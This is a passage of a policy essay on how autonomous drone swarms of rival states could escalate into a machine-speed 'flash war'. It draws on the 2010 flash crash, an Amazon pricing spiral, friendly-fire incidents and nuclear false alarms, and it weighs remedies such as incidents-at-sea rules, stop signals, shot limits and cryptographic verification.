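4. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, because few other buyers remained.
5. By 2:45:28 p.m., the price had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computer then halted trading in the futures for five seconds.
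6. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 p.m. it was almost back to where it had started.

The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.

Under the 9 per cent rule, the program sold a small share of the trading volume. On a normal day, such sales hardly move the price, because heavy trading means that there are many buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from programs reselling the same contracts, so the rule allowed heavy selling when buyers were scarce. In a passage reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the regulators warn that high volume is not a reliable sign of a market's ability to absorb sales.

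The program sold 9 more contracts for every 100 traded, a gain of only 0.09. Selling and volume could keep increasing each other only if each contract sold caused more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. Buy-and-hold investors would never produce that much trading, but programs that resell within seconds might. The same rule could therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on the counterparties.

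A faster feedback loop began just before the pause. Many investors had placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a preset level. Each fall triggered more of these orders, which pushed the price lower. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reports in an account on the SEC's website that the last drop was 12.75 index points in about half a second, and that the final 6 points took five milliseconds.

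Kirilenko and his co-authors examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, across more than 15,000 accounts. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and measured how their buying and selling related to price changes from second to second. That relationship did not change when prices collapsed. The programs were following much the same rules as on the three ordinary days, so somebody who had watched them on those days would have found nothing wrong. The fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, which was more than the intermediaries could absorb, since all of them together never held more than 6,000.

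### An argument about causes

The fund manager, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had disrupted the market, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could and by selling about 2,000 contracts as buyers disappeared.

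The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen propose a different mechanism in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. A large seller in one market normally reaches buyers in others through arbitrageurs, who buy from him and quickly resell elsewhere (Menkveld 2017). If the arbitrageurs withdraw, he can sell only to local buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for such a breakdown suggestive.

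Even basic facts about the sale are disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund manager's program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which execute at once. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains contested.

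Several of these explanations can be true together. A smaller sale, more patient high-frequency traders or a working link to other markets might each have prevented the crash, so there may be no single program at fault. The investigators disagreed even though they had a record of every trade, including the account and the time to the second. After a battle between swarms, each government would have only its own side's logs and might have only hours to decide whether the other had attacked on purpose.

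### Five seconds without trading

A circuit breaker called Stop Logic stopped the futures market. It activated when a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then ran an auction, as it does each morning, to find a price at which trading could restart.

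The best evidence that the pause worked comes from comparing futures with shares, which had no such pause. CME Group testified that the two fell almost in step until the pause, when futures stopped falling and shares kept going down. Over the whole crisis, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 p.m. CME Group was praising its own product, and buyers might have returned to the futures market anyway. But the timing is hard to dismiss, and the market recovered without anyone having to repair a program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's software was still selling at 2:51 p.m., while the market was rising.

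The pause was possible because every E-mini order went through one exchange, which could stop all traders at once. Two hostile armies would each have to trust the other to stop, which no trader had to do.

Markets had two other protections. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but a missile hit cannot be reversed. Falling prices also attracted new buyers, who stood to profit from the recovery, whereas damage to a swarm can invite further attacks because a weakened enemy is a more tempting target.

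### A textbook for $23,698,655.93

In April 2011 a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

Eisen watched the prices and worked out the two multipliers given earlier. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it had no copy and would have to buy one if a customer ordered it.

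| Event | Profnath's price | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| First prices seen | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| Profnath multiplies its rival's price by 0.9983 | $2,194,441 | $2,198,178 |
| Bordeebook multiplies its rival's price by 1.270589 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| Ten full rounds after the first prices | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

Each full round of repricing multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or 1.2684. Ten rounds multiply it by 10.78, which takes $2,198,178 to almost exactly $23,698,655.93, the peak that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates to 18 April. If the spiral started near the price of a used copy, it had run for about 45 rounds before anyone in Eisen's laboratory saw it.

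This spiral was slow. The sellers' programs completed about one round a day, and a person could have intervened at any time, but nobody was monitoring them. An upper price limit in either program would have stopped the spiral, but Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* quotes Eisen's remark that neither had a built-in sanity check on its prices.

Someone at profnath eventually noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97. One side could therefore end the spiral alone without losing anything, whereas a swarm that ceases fire first may suffer losses. The price cut did not remove the cause of the spiral. With both rules still running, prices would have climbed again from $134.97.

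### A gun that fired at a friend's decoys

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at chaff released by a friendly ship, the American battleship *Missouri*. Chaff is a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The *Missouri* was shelling an Iraqi-held island at the time, and the two ships were two to three miles apart. About four rounds hit the battleship and one went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt, according to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*.

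The Pentagon calls the burst a malfunction and places it during a real Iraqi missile attack, in which a British destroyer shot the missile down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst after that attack. In its account, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the others that a second missile was probably on its way. The *Missouri* released its chaff in response, and the gun locked on to it.

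If this account is right, a person's mistake on one ship led a second ship to defend itself, and that defence triggered an automatic weapon on a third. Each reaction was reasonable given what the crew or software could detect. The gun may have worked as designed, since chaff is made to look like a target on radar, in which case a component test would have found no fault.

The incident ended after one burst because the *Missouri* did not shoot back, but a hostile ship set to return fire automatically might have.

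### Patriot batteries in 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft within two weeks, and in a third incident a friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes and communication links it needed to check. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, so they fired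 in self-defence.

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's instruments warned the pilot that a radar was tracking him, and he fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the Patriot's radar but killed no one.

On 2 April another battery tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, the crew made their launchers ready without realising that the system, in automatic firing mode, would then launch immediately. The battery fired two missiles, which destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

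A Patriot misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the F-16 fired a real anti-radiation missile in response to a Patriot's radar. If both reactions had been automatic and had occurred in the same encounter, each could have reinforced the other's error.

The Patriot crews were formally in charge, but John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the US Army, blamed the mistakes on an uncritical trust in automation. Mistakes were also likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it will report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An autonomous swarm on a long peacetime patrol would face a worse ratio, because nearly everything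 it meets will be harmless.

Since everyone was on the same side, investigators could at least question the crews and aircrews, compare their records and change the procedures. Even between friendly forces, information may arrive too late to prevent a shot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s within about a minute, hitting one. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets appeared as unknown contacts despite several data points that should have identified them as friendly. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." People, not an autonomous system, fired those missiles, and a rival would not normally have a voice circuit to call on.

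### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and cancelled the alarm after about six minutes.

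On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and different command posts saw different totals. Bomber crews started their engines before officers decided that the attack was not real. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

In the most famous case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, though he could not be certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system.

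In all three cases, a person checked the warning against something the faulty component did not control, such as a separate radar or a judgement about how an enemy would behave. Software could make some of these checks, and a program that required confirmation from an independent sensor would have rejected all three alarms. Petrov's judgement is harder to automate because nobody had listed it in advance as a test for a real attack.

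Such judgements also have to be right every time. A US Senate report recorded 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate whether an attack was under way. If a program had a 99 per cent chance of correctly rejecting each of these alarms, independently of the others, its chance of rejecting all 147 would be 0.99 to the power of 147, or about 23 per cent.

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the computer scientist Alan Borning drew on the American failures to argue that the two superpowers' warning systems and nuclear forces formed one system. Each country watched the other's forces and could raise its own alert in response. In a crisis, an American false alarm might lead to preparations that Soviet sensors would detect, and the Soviet preparations that followed might then seem to confirm the American alarm. Nobody could test the combined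 system realistically, because such a test would need both sides' forces on high alert in a real crisis.

Borning described the problem of the combined system thirty years before Altmann and Sauer applied it to swarms. Borning's argument, like theirs, is about structure, and the false alarms do not show that the two systems were strongly linked. The known Soviet response to the alarm of November 1979 was a letter from Leonid Brezhnev to President Carter, several days later, about the danger of such errors. The alarm also came when there was no acute confrontation. Borning was concerned about a false alarm during a crisis, when both sides would be watching for an attack and more willing to believe in one.

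### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces adapt their machines to each other faster than most armies' procurement offices can write a requirement. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a satellite-guided artillery shell hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine began using it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. A test range running 20 live trials a day would complete 840 in those six weeks. If none failed, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 280, but only for the conditions before Russia adapted.

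Small attack drones have gone through several rounds of countermeasures. Most carried a camera and depended on a radio link to a pilot. When jammers blocked the link, builders changed frequencies, and jammers were adapted to block those too. Russian units then began to fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukrainian units copied them. Both sides also added software that can finish an attack after the pilot has chosen a target and lost contact. Jamming therefore encourages autonomy, because a weapon that needs no link can keep working when links are jammed.

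This adaptation is strong evidence that a rival's behaviour can change within weeks. It is weaker evidence about a flash war, because engineers, workshops and commanders decide on each change, and the two sides were already at war. None of it shows one machine's reaction provoking a stronger reaction from another.

The closest reports come from Ukrainian specialists, who have described Russian reconnaissance drones that swerve automatically when an interceptor drone comes close. If the interceptor's software then corrects its course, the two machines are reacting to each other without human intervention. But the encounter ends when one escapes or crashes, and neither calls in heavier weapons, so the machines can react very strongly to each other without escalating the fighting.

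The claim that an autonomous Russian drone carried out the July 2026 strike in the Zaporizhzhia region remains unproven. Wreckage with a camera and an image-processing chip would show that the drone could have recognised a target, but not that it chose one without a pilot. The absence of a radio signal would not prove this either, because the drone might have lost contact after a person selected the target, or have been flying to fixed coordinates. Convincing evidence would have to include the software settings or a log from that flight, and Russia, which has the best access to them, has the least reason to publish them.

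Even with such proof, the strike would show only a weapon choosing its own target, not two opposing systems interacting. As of October 2026, no public record documents two opposing autonomous weapons escalating violence by reacting to each other. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because short encounters between drones may leave only wreckage, and establishing which machine reacted to which would usually require both sides' data. A large escalation would be much harder to miss.

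### Have accidents caused wars?

Many historians and political scientists doubt that wars start by accident. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that states go to war because their leaders decide to, even when they misjudge the result. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter tested a related fear, that a state expecting an imminent attack will start a war by striking first. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found only three that began this way: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

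Some accidents that could have served as a reason for war did not lead to one, which also supports the sceptics. In March 2022 India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistani officers tracked its flight of about seven minutes, and it crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan protested and demanded an investigation but did not retaliate, although India took two days to admit the error publicly. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States accepted Iraq's explanation that the attack was a mistake.

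These cases are good evidence that leaders often look for a way out of a war they do not want, even after deaths and even when the other side is slow to explain itself. But the incidents stayed small because people had time to show restraint. Pakistani officers had seven minutes to watch a single missile, and their government had days to choose a response. Two swarms that react every second would complete about 400 replies in those seven minutes, if their ammunition lasted.

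The low historical rate of accidental war therefore does not apply to the automated part of a fight, because it comes from a system in which people made decisions between the steps. Reiter's count does not measure how often a swarm's software would mistake a fault for an attack. A state could write restraint into that software, but only before it knew anything about the incident. Petrov's case suggests that some good reasons for doubt occur to people only when they see the particular alarm.

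The sceptics' case holds for the slower part of the fight. Once the swarms have run out of ammunition, leaders can decide whether to continue, and they may hold back, as Pakistan did after India's missile. But the provocation would be larger. India fired a single missile that killed nobody, whereas the two governments would face dozens of destroyed machines, perhaps some dead sailors, and no agreed account of who fired first. The attack on the *Stark* shows that even 37 deaths need not lead to war, but the United States was leaning towards Iraq and had little wish to fight it. Two states already in a crisis over a stretch of sea would be less inclined to believe each other.

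## Remedies and the record of agreements between rivals

North and South can each restrain their own weapons, and they can agree on limits. Any such remedy can be judged by whether it works if only one side adopts it, what it reveals to the enemy, and whether the enemy can check it. A limit that South cannot check may still keep North's drones from making a mistake, but it will do little to calm South.

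### What one state can do alone

The table assumes that North adopts each measure and South changes nothing.

| Measure | Effect if only North adopts it | What South learns if North announces it | Can South check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker automatic replies | Exchanges fade if the product of the two gains falls below 1 | How cheaply it can raid | Hardly, since North may switch rules in a crisis |
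| Delayed replies | Helps if a person or a second sensor uses the time | How long it can attack unanswered | Hardly, for the same reason |
| A fixed area | North's machines start no fights outside it | Where it is safe from them | Partly, by tracking the drones |
| A limit on shots | Caps North's share of the shooting | How many decoys will exhaust the swarm | Only if the limit is physical, such as a small magazine |
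| Human approval for the first shot | Most of North's false alarms start no fight | That jamming the radio link may disarm the swarm | No |
| Separation from nuclear command | The loss of a swarm does not automatically raise the nuclear alert | Little | Hardly |

Limiting the number of shots one swarm can fire can also reduce the number fired by the other. In the earlier example, two swarms, each with a gain of 1.2 and fifty munitions, fired almost a hundred shots between them. Suppose that North's swarm fires the first stray shot but can fire only ten in all. If South's swarm only answers fire, it sends back 1.2 shots for each of North's, so the exchange ends after about nine seconds, with ten shots from North and twelve from South. North can adopt this limit without an agreement. However, the limit makes North more vulnerable to a deliberate attack, because its swarm will be defenceless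 after its tenth shot and South can use cheap decoys to draw those ten.

If South's drones close at 100 metres a second, a three-second pause lets them come 300 metres nearer, so North has to keep its swarm further back or accept losses. Altmann and Sauer report that supporters of autonomous weapons argue a machine can wait before it returns fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. That is a good argument for a cheap drone on patrol, but it is weaker for a swarm that protects a crewed ship, since waiting would endanger the crew.

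A fixed area has a similar drawback. If North keeps its armed drones 20 kilometres from the disputed line, South can operate freely in the gap, and its drones can retreat there because North's will not follow.

Requiring human approval for the first shot helps somewhat even when only one side does it. If each fleet has one false alarm every five days within reach of the other, false alarms could start two fights in that time. North's rule prevents the fights its own false alarms would start, unless the officer makes the same mistake as the software, as the Patriot crews did. The rule's military drawbacks are delay and dependence on a radio link. North also has to decide what its drones do when South jams the link. Drones that hold fire may be lost, but letting them fire when the link fails would bring back the original danger under crisis conditions.

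CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) points out that commanders may be unable to recall drones that can work without a link, so the drones could go on attacking after the two governments have agreed to a ceasefire. North could make each drone's permission to fire expire after, say, thirty minutes unless an operator renews it. A shorter period would make a ceasefire more reliable but would let South disarm the swarm by jamming it for less time.

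Separation from nuclear command means that no program may turn the loss of a swarm into a nuclear alert or launch, and that armed drones stay away from the rival's warning radars and missile submarines. Keeping drones away means giving up useful targets, because some radars and antennas serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The rule against automatic alerts and launches excludes a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. CNAS notes that a state that fears such an attack may see a dead hand as its best deterrent. Without one, it might be more tempted to strike early on an uncertain warning. For most states, separation probably still requires the smallest sacrifice of any item in the table, since few want a machine to decide on nuclear retaliation. CNAS expects states to sign such a pledge only if it already fits their practice,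 so they would lose little if a rival cheated.

North may also want South to believe in its restraint. Patell and Guest distinguish two ways of making a promise believable. A government can "tie its hands", for instance by promising publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Or it can make the forbidden act difficult or impossible, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. A public promise never to fire more than ten shots would tie North's hands, while a drone with a single launch tube is close to a foreclosure guarantee. South can photograph the launch tube, but North cannot add more tubes overnight if a real war begins.

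### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and cut across each other's bows. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Captains far from their capitals had to guess whether the other side's manoeuvre was harassment or the start of an attack.

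The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It did not limit the number or type of ships. It set rules for how they behave near each other:

- Ships follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions, and a ship that is watching another stays far enough away not to endanger or hinder it. The text gives no distance in metres.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots do not simulate attacks on them.
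- Ships signal their intentions with agreed signals, and each navy warns of dangerous exercises in advance by radio.
- After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés. Delegations of naval officers meet every year to go through the cases.

The agreement is unusual when judged by the three questions. It needs both sides, but it reveals almost nothing, since a captain can keep his guns pointed fore and aft without disclosing how they work. Each navy can check compliance by looking, because the forbidden acts are only useful if the other side sees them.

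The evidence that the agreement worked is favourable but thin. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it "a quiet success" in a 1985 article and reported a marked fall in serious incidents. CNAS refers to its "perceived success". During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets manoeuvred around each other in the Mediterranean without a serious clash. But the navies kept many of their reports secret, and relations between the two countries were already improving when they signed, so nobody can say how much the rules contributed. The agreement also did not prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

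Similar agreements have been less effective elsewhere. The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime consultation in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents have continued. The comparison suggests that the Soviet-American rules worked partly because both navies wanted to operate in the same waters and accepted that the other would be there. Where one side wants the other to leave, it may make risky manoeuvres as a deliberate policy.

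The agreements India and China made in 1996 and 2005 for their disputed Himalayan border are closer to a limit on gain, because they restricted the means each side could use to retaliate. They did not prevent the clashes of 2020, in which both sides retaliated and at least twenty Indian soldiers died. But the soldiers mostly fought without firearms, as the agreements required, and CNAS judges that this probably kept the number of deaths down.

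### The same idea for machines

CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, mainly for drones in the air and at sea. Governments would tell each other where they plan to deploy such systems, and officers could ask questions about a machine's behaviour, possibly over a hotline. The central element would be rules of the road for the machines. CNAS compares these with prize law, which for centuries governed how the captains of warships and licensed private raiders, who could not ask for instructions at sea, treated the ships they met.

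The proposal is easier to verify than a treaty on software, because a rival nearby can see how a drone flies but not the program it runs. South can check a rule about approach distances with its own radar, without asking for North's code.

This also eases the conflict between transparency and security. In the earlier example, North had to learn the exact speed and distance that trigger South's drones to confirm that they would not fire first. A rule that no armed drone may approach within five kilometres of the other side's drones lets South keep both secret, because a drone that obeys the rule never comes near the firing threshold.

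Distance also gives each side more time to react. At a closing speed of 100 metres a second, a gap of 100 metres leaves one second, five kilometres leaves 50 seconds, and 30 kilometres leaves five minutes. Fifty seconds is enough to compare readings from several sensors, and five minutes may be enough for an officer to decide. Against a missile that flies one kilometre a second, though, 30 kilometres leaves only half a minute. The rule would help most with small, slow drones, which also carry the greatest danger of a machine-speed battle.

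A distance rule has two weaknesses. The first ship or drone to occupy a place gains a zone five kilometres wide around it, which is valuable in disputed water. And if North keeps its distance but South does not, North has to retreat repeatedly or stop obeying the rule. CNAS raises a similar problem with areas closed to autonomous weapons. Such areas would help most in places that two states both claim, but either state may fear that staying out will weaken its claim.

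Another possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", in which no autonomous system fires unless someone has fired on it. CNAS argues that this could be stable if both sides adopt it. One state could also announce the posture alone, as a driver might announce which side of the road he will use and advise others to do the same. That comparison holds if both states only want to avoid an accidental clash. But a state that would profit from a surprise attack could exploit the announcement, because its rival has committed not to fire first.

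The posture also does not specify what happens after a stray shot. Two swarms with gains of 1.2 can both obey it, and the exchange will still grow because each has been fired on. The posture would need a limit on the size of the reply. It also depends on sensors that can tell a shot from a glint of sunlight.

CNAS would like the rules to be self-enforcing, so that breaking them harms the violator. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. In the First World War, by contrast, prize law required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire, and the rule collapsed. If drones that keep their distance or wait for the enemy to fire first lose battles, rules requiring such restraint are likely to last through a tense peace and fail soon after a war begins. They would still have served their purpose if they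 kept an accident from starting a war.

The agreement might also require drones to carry lights, paint or radio signals that show how autonomous they are, though this idea is less promising. A captain who knows that no person is steering the drone ahead may be slower to read a sudden turn as a deliberate threat. But the marking may be wrong, since the owner can switch modes without changing the paint. CNAS adds that even operators have misunderstood what mode their own system was in, and an enemy would find it even harder to tell.

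### Hotlines and a shared stop signal

A hotline cannot interrupt a 20-second battle, but it can affect what the two governments do afterwards, when North may want to tell South that the first turn was a fault. Washington and Moscow have had such a line since 1963, and India and Pakistan have one too. A line is useful only if somebody answers it, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

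To act within seconds, the machines themselves would have to receive the message. A mutual circuit breaker could work as follows:

1. The two states agree on a trigger, such as ten shots within a minute, and on a coded stop message that either may send.
2. When a command post detects the trigger, it broadcasts the message.
3. Both swarms stop firing and move apart.
4. The halt lasts ten minutes unless both governments extend it.

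In the earlier example, a swarm that ceased fire still drew about three more salvos because the other side's sensors took three seconds to detect that it had stopped. The message could cut that delay to a fraction of a second. But each swarm would have to obey a message from its enemy, which the traders in the futures market did not have to do.

Anyone who could forge such a message, including a third state or a group that wanted one side to lose, could switch off both swarms. Modern cryptography can prevent most forgery. The command post signs each message with a secret key, and the drones carry only a matching public key that can check a signature but cannot produce one, so a captured drone does not help a forger. A number and a time in each message stop an enemy from reusing a recorded one. The remaining technical dangers are a stolen secret key, jamming that blocks the message, and faults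 in the receiver, which gives the enemy another way to send data into the weapon.

Cryptography cannot prevent the rightful owner of a key from misusing it. Suppose North fires thirty munitions and then sends a genuine stop message. If South's swarm obeys, it takes the losses without firing back. If South expects this trick, it will program its swarm to finish firing back before it obeys, and the message will no longer stop the exchange. A losing side could also call a halt to bring up fresh drones.

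The states could deter misuse by attaching penalties to the message. For example, the side that sends it might have to withdraw 20 kilometres and could use it only once a month. That would discourage a false stop during a routine patrol, but not during an invasion, when a ten-minute advantage could outweigh any later penalty. A mutual breaker is therefore plausible only for small encounters in which both sides would lose more from a battle than they could gain from one false stop.

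An exchange also ends if each side limits the number of shots its own weapons can fire, and neither side has to accept an order from the other. But such a limit depends only on the number of shots, so it would not stop the weapons early if, for example, news arrived that the first shot was an accident.

### Nuclear locks and what they suggest for software

Each side also has an interest in the quality of the other's safety work, because a fault in South's software can start a battle that North does not want. The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began to fit them with permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that keep a weapon from working until its crew receives a code from higher command. An unauthorized Soviet launch would have been as bad for Americans as one of their own, so American officials had a reason to want the Soviets to install locks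 too. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear it.

When Chinese specialists asked about the locks in the 1990s, the United States refused, because a detailed answer could have revealed how American warheads worked. After 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its weapons but withheld its advanced locks. In the 1990s, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years on protecting nuclear material.

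Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that whether the United States shared safety and security technology depended on how complicated the technology was. A state can share a simple idea in a speech, with little trust or risk. Complicated safety technology depends on practical know-how that specialists must teach each other in person, and they can hardly do this without discussing the weapon itself. Sharing it therefore requires trust between the two scientific communities, which takes years to build. A handful of cases cannot confirm this explanation, since they also differed politically, but the distinction is useful for software.

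Some safety features resemble the basic lock. North could tell South that it counts shots in a separate device, that permission to fire expires unless renewed, or that its software waits for two independent sensors before it classifies a turn as an attack. It could also publish a list of the kinds of accidents its testers look for. North could do all of this without sharing any code, and a shot counter would not make South's drones fight better.

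Other features are hard to separate from fighting skill. The best way to reduce false alarms is to recognise attacks more accurately, but a swarm that does so will also be better at finding real targets. Nuclear locks did not raise this problem, because they did not make missiles more accurate. CNAS notes the same trade-off in sharing test methods. If North explains how to test military AI well, South may field weapons that are both safer and more effective. North then has to decide whether it fears a reliable enemy swarm more than an unreliable one. The unreliable swarm is probably the greater danger in a crisis that neither side wants, but a general who expects a war anyway may fear the reliable one more.

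RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that cooperation on risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical help. It also draws a second lesson from the locks, that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. Such contacts between the United States and China have weakened. The two countries opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but according to the American organisation NTI, strategic competition has since derailed their official talks on the subject. Specialists without government authority still met at the centre in July 2026.

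### Why an inspection of code proves so little

Treaty verification of physical weapons relies on features that are slow to change. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The owner could not alter the reading by typing a command, and experts on both sides could agree on what it meant.

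A weapon's program is a file in a computer's memory. Armies build their drones to accept new files quickly, as the American directive requires. Suppose inspectors read South's program and find a gain of 0.5. After they leave, a technician sends another file to all 200 drones by the same route as a normal update. The aircraft's weight, shape and heat do not change. If the inspectors return to check which version a drone carries, the new program can report the old version's name.

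Fujimoto and Benz compare the situation with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal system of inspection. Many private laboratories have the relevant skills, and the same equipment can be used for medicine and weapons. They expect military AI to be harder still, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

Altmann and Sauer therefore look to the use of a weapon instead of its contents, with sealed data recorders. Mark Gubrud and Altmann had described a scheme of this kind in a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. In outline:

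1. A sealed recorder stores what the sensors and the operator saw and who ordered each shot.
2. Soon after an attack, the owner gives the record's hash to an international body but keeps the record itself secret.
3. If another state later challenges the attack, the owner opens that part of the record to investigators.
4. The investigators calculate the hash again. If it matches, the owner has not altered the record since handing over the hash.

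The recorders are meant to show that a person ordered an attack. They could also help after a clash between swarms, when each government has only its own logs. If both sides hand over hashes of their logs within a minute, neither can rewrite its account after seeing the other's, and investigators could later combine the two records. A recorder cannot show that it captured everything, since a state could fire from a drone without one. False signals fed to the sensors would also produce a false record with a valid hash. Recorders provide evidence only after a fight, and their value beforehand is that each side knows a lie may be exposed.

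Newer proposals use cryptography to check the weapon's program or its origin without publishing it.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The state hands over a hash of its program before deployment | A program it shows later is the same one | Whether the drones ran that program |
| *Remote attestation*: a protected chip calculates the hash of the program it loads and signs the result | This chip loaded the approved program at that moment | Whether a second computer controls the gun |
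| *Zero-knowledge proof*: the owner proves a statement about a program without showing it | The program with this hash obeys the stated limit | Whether the sensors feed it the truth, and whether the drones run it |
| Meters on computer chips record how much computing a state uses for training | Roughly how large a model the state has trained | Small networks of the kind a drone carries |

The zero-knowledge proof most directly addresses the problem of secret response rules. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads in 2014, in which an inspector could confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning anything about its design. In the earlier example, South's drones fire at anything nearby that closes at more than 80 metres a second. South could prove that its program holds fire against everything slower than 50 metres a second without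 revealing the figure of 80. North would learn that a slow approach is safe, which South may want it to know. In principle, each state could also prove that its gain never exceeds 0.8. The product of the two gains would then be at most 0.64, and any exchange would fade.

South would first need an ordinary proof that its program has this property, and such proofs exist only for small networks or simple devices. Turning one into a zero-knowledge proof adds a lot of computation. The method is therefore more realistic for a shot counter or a simple rule that overrides the network than for the network itself.

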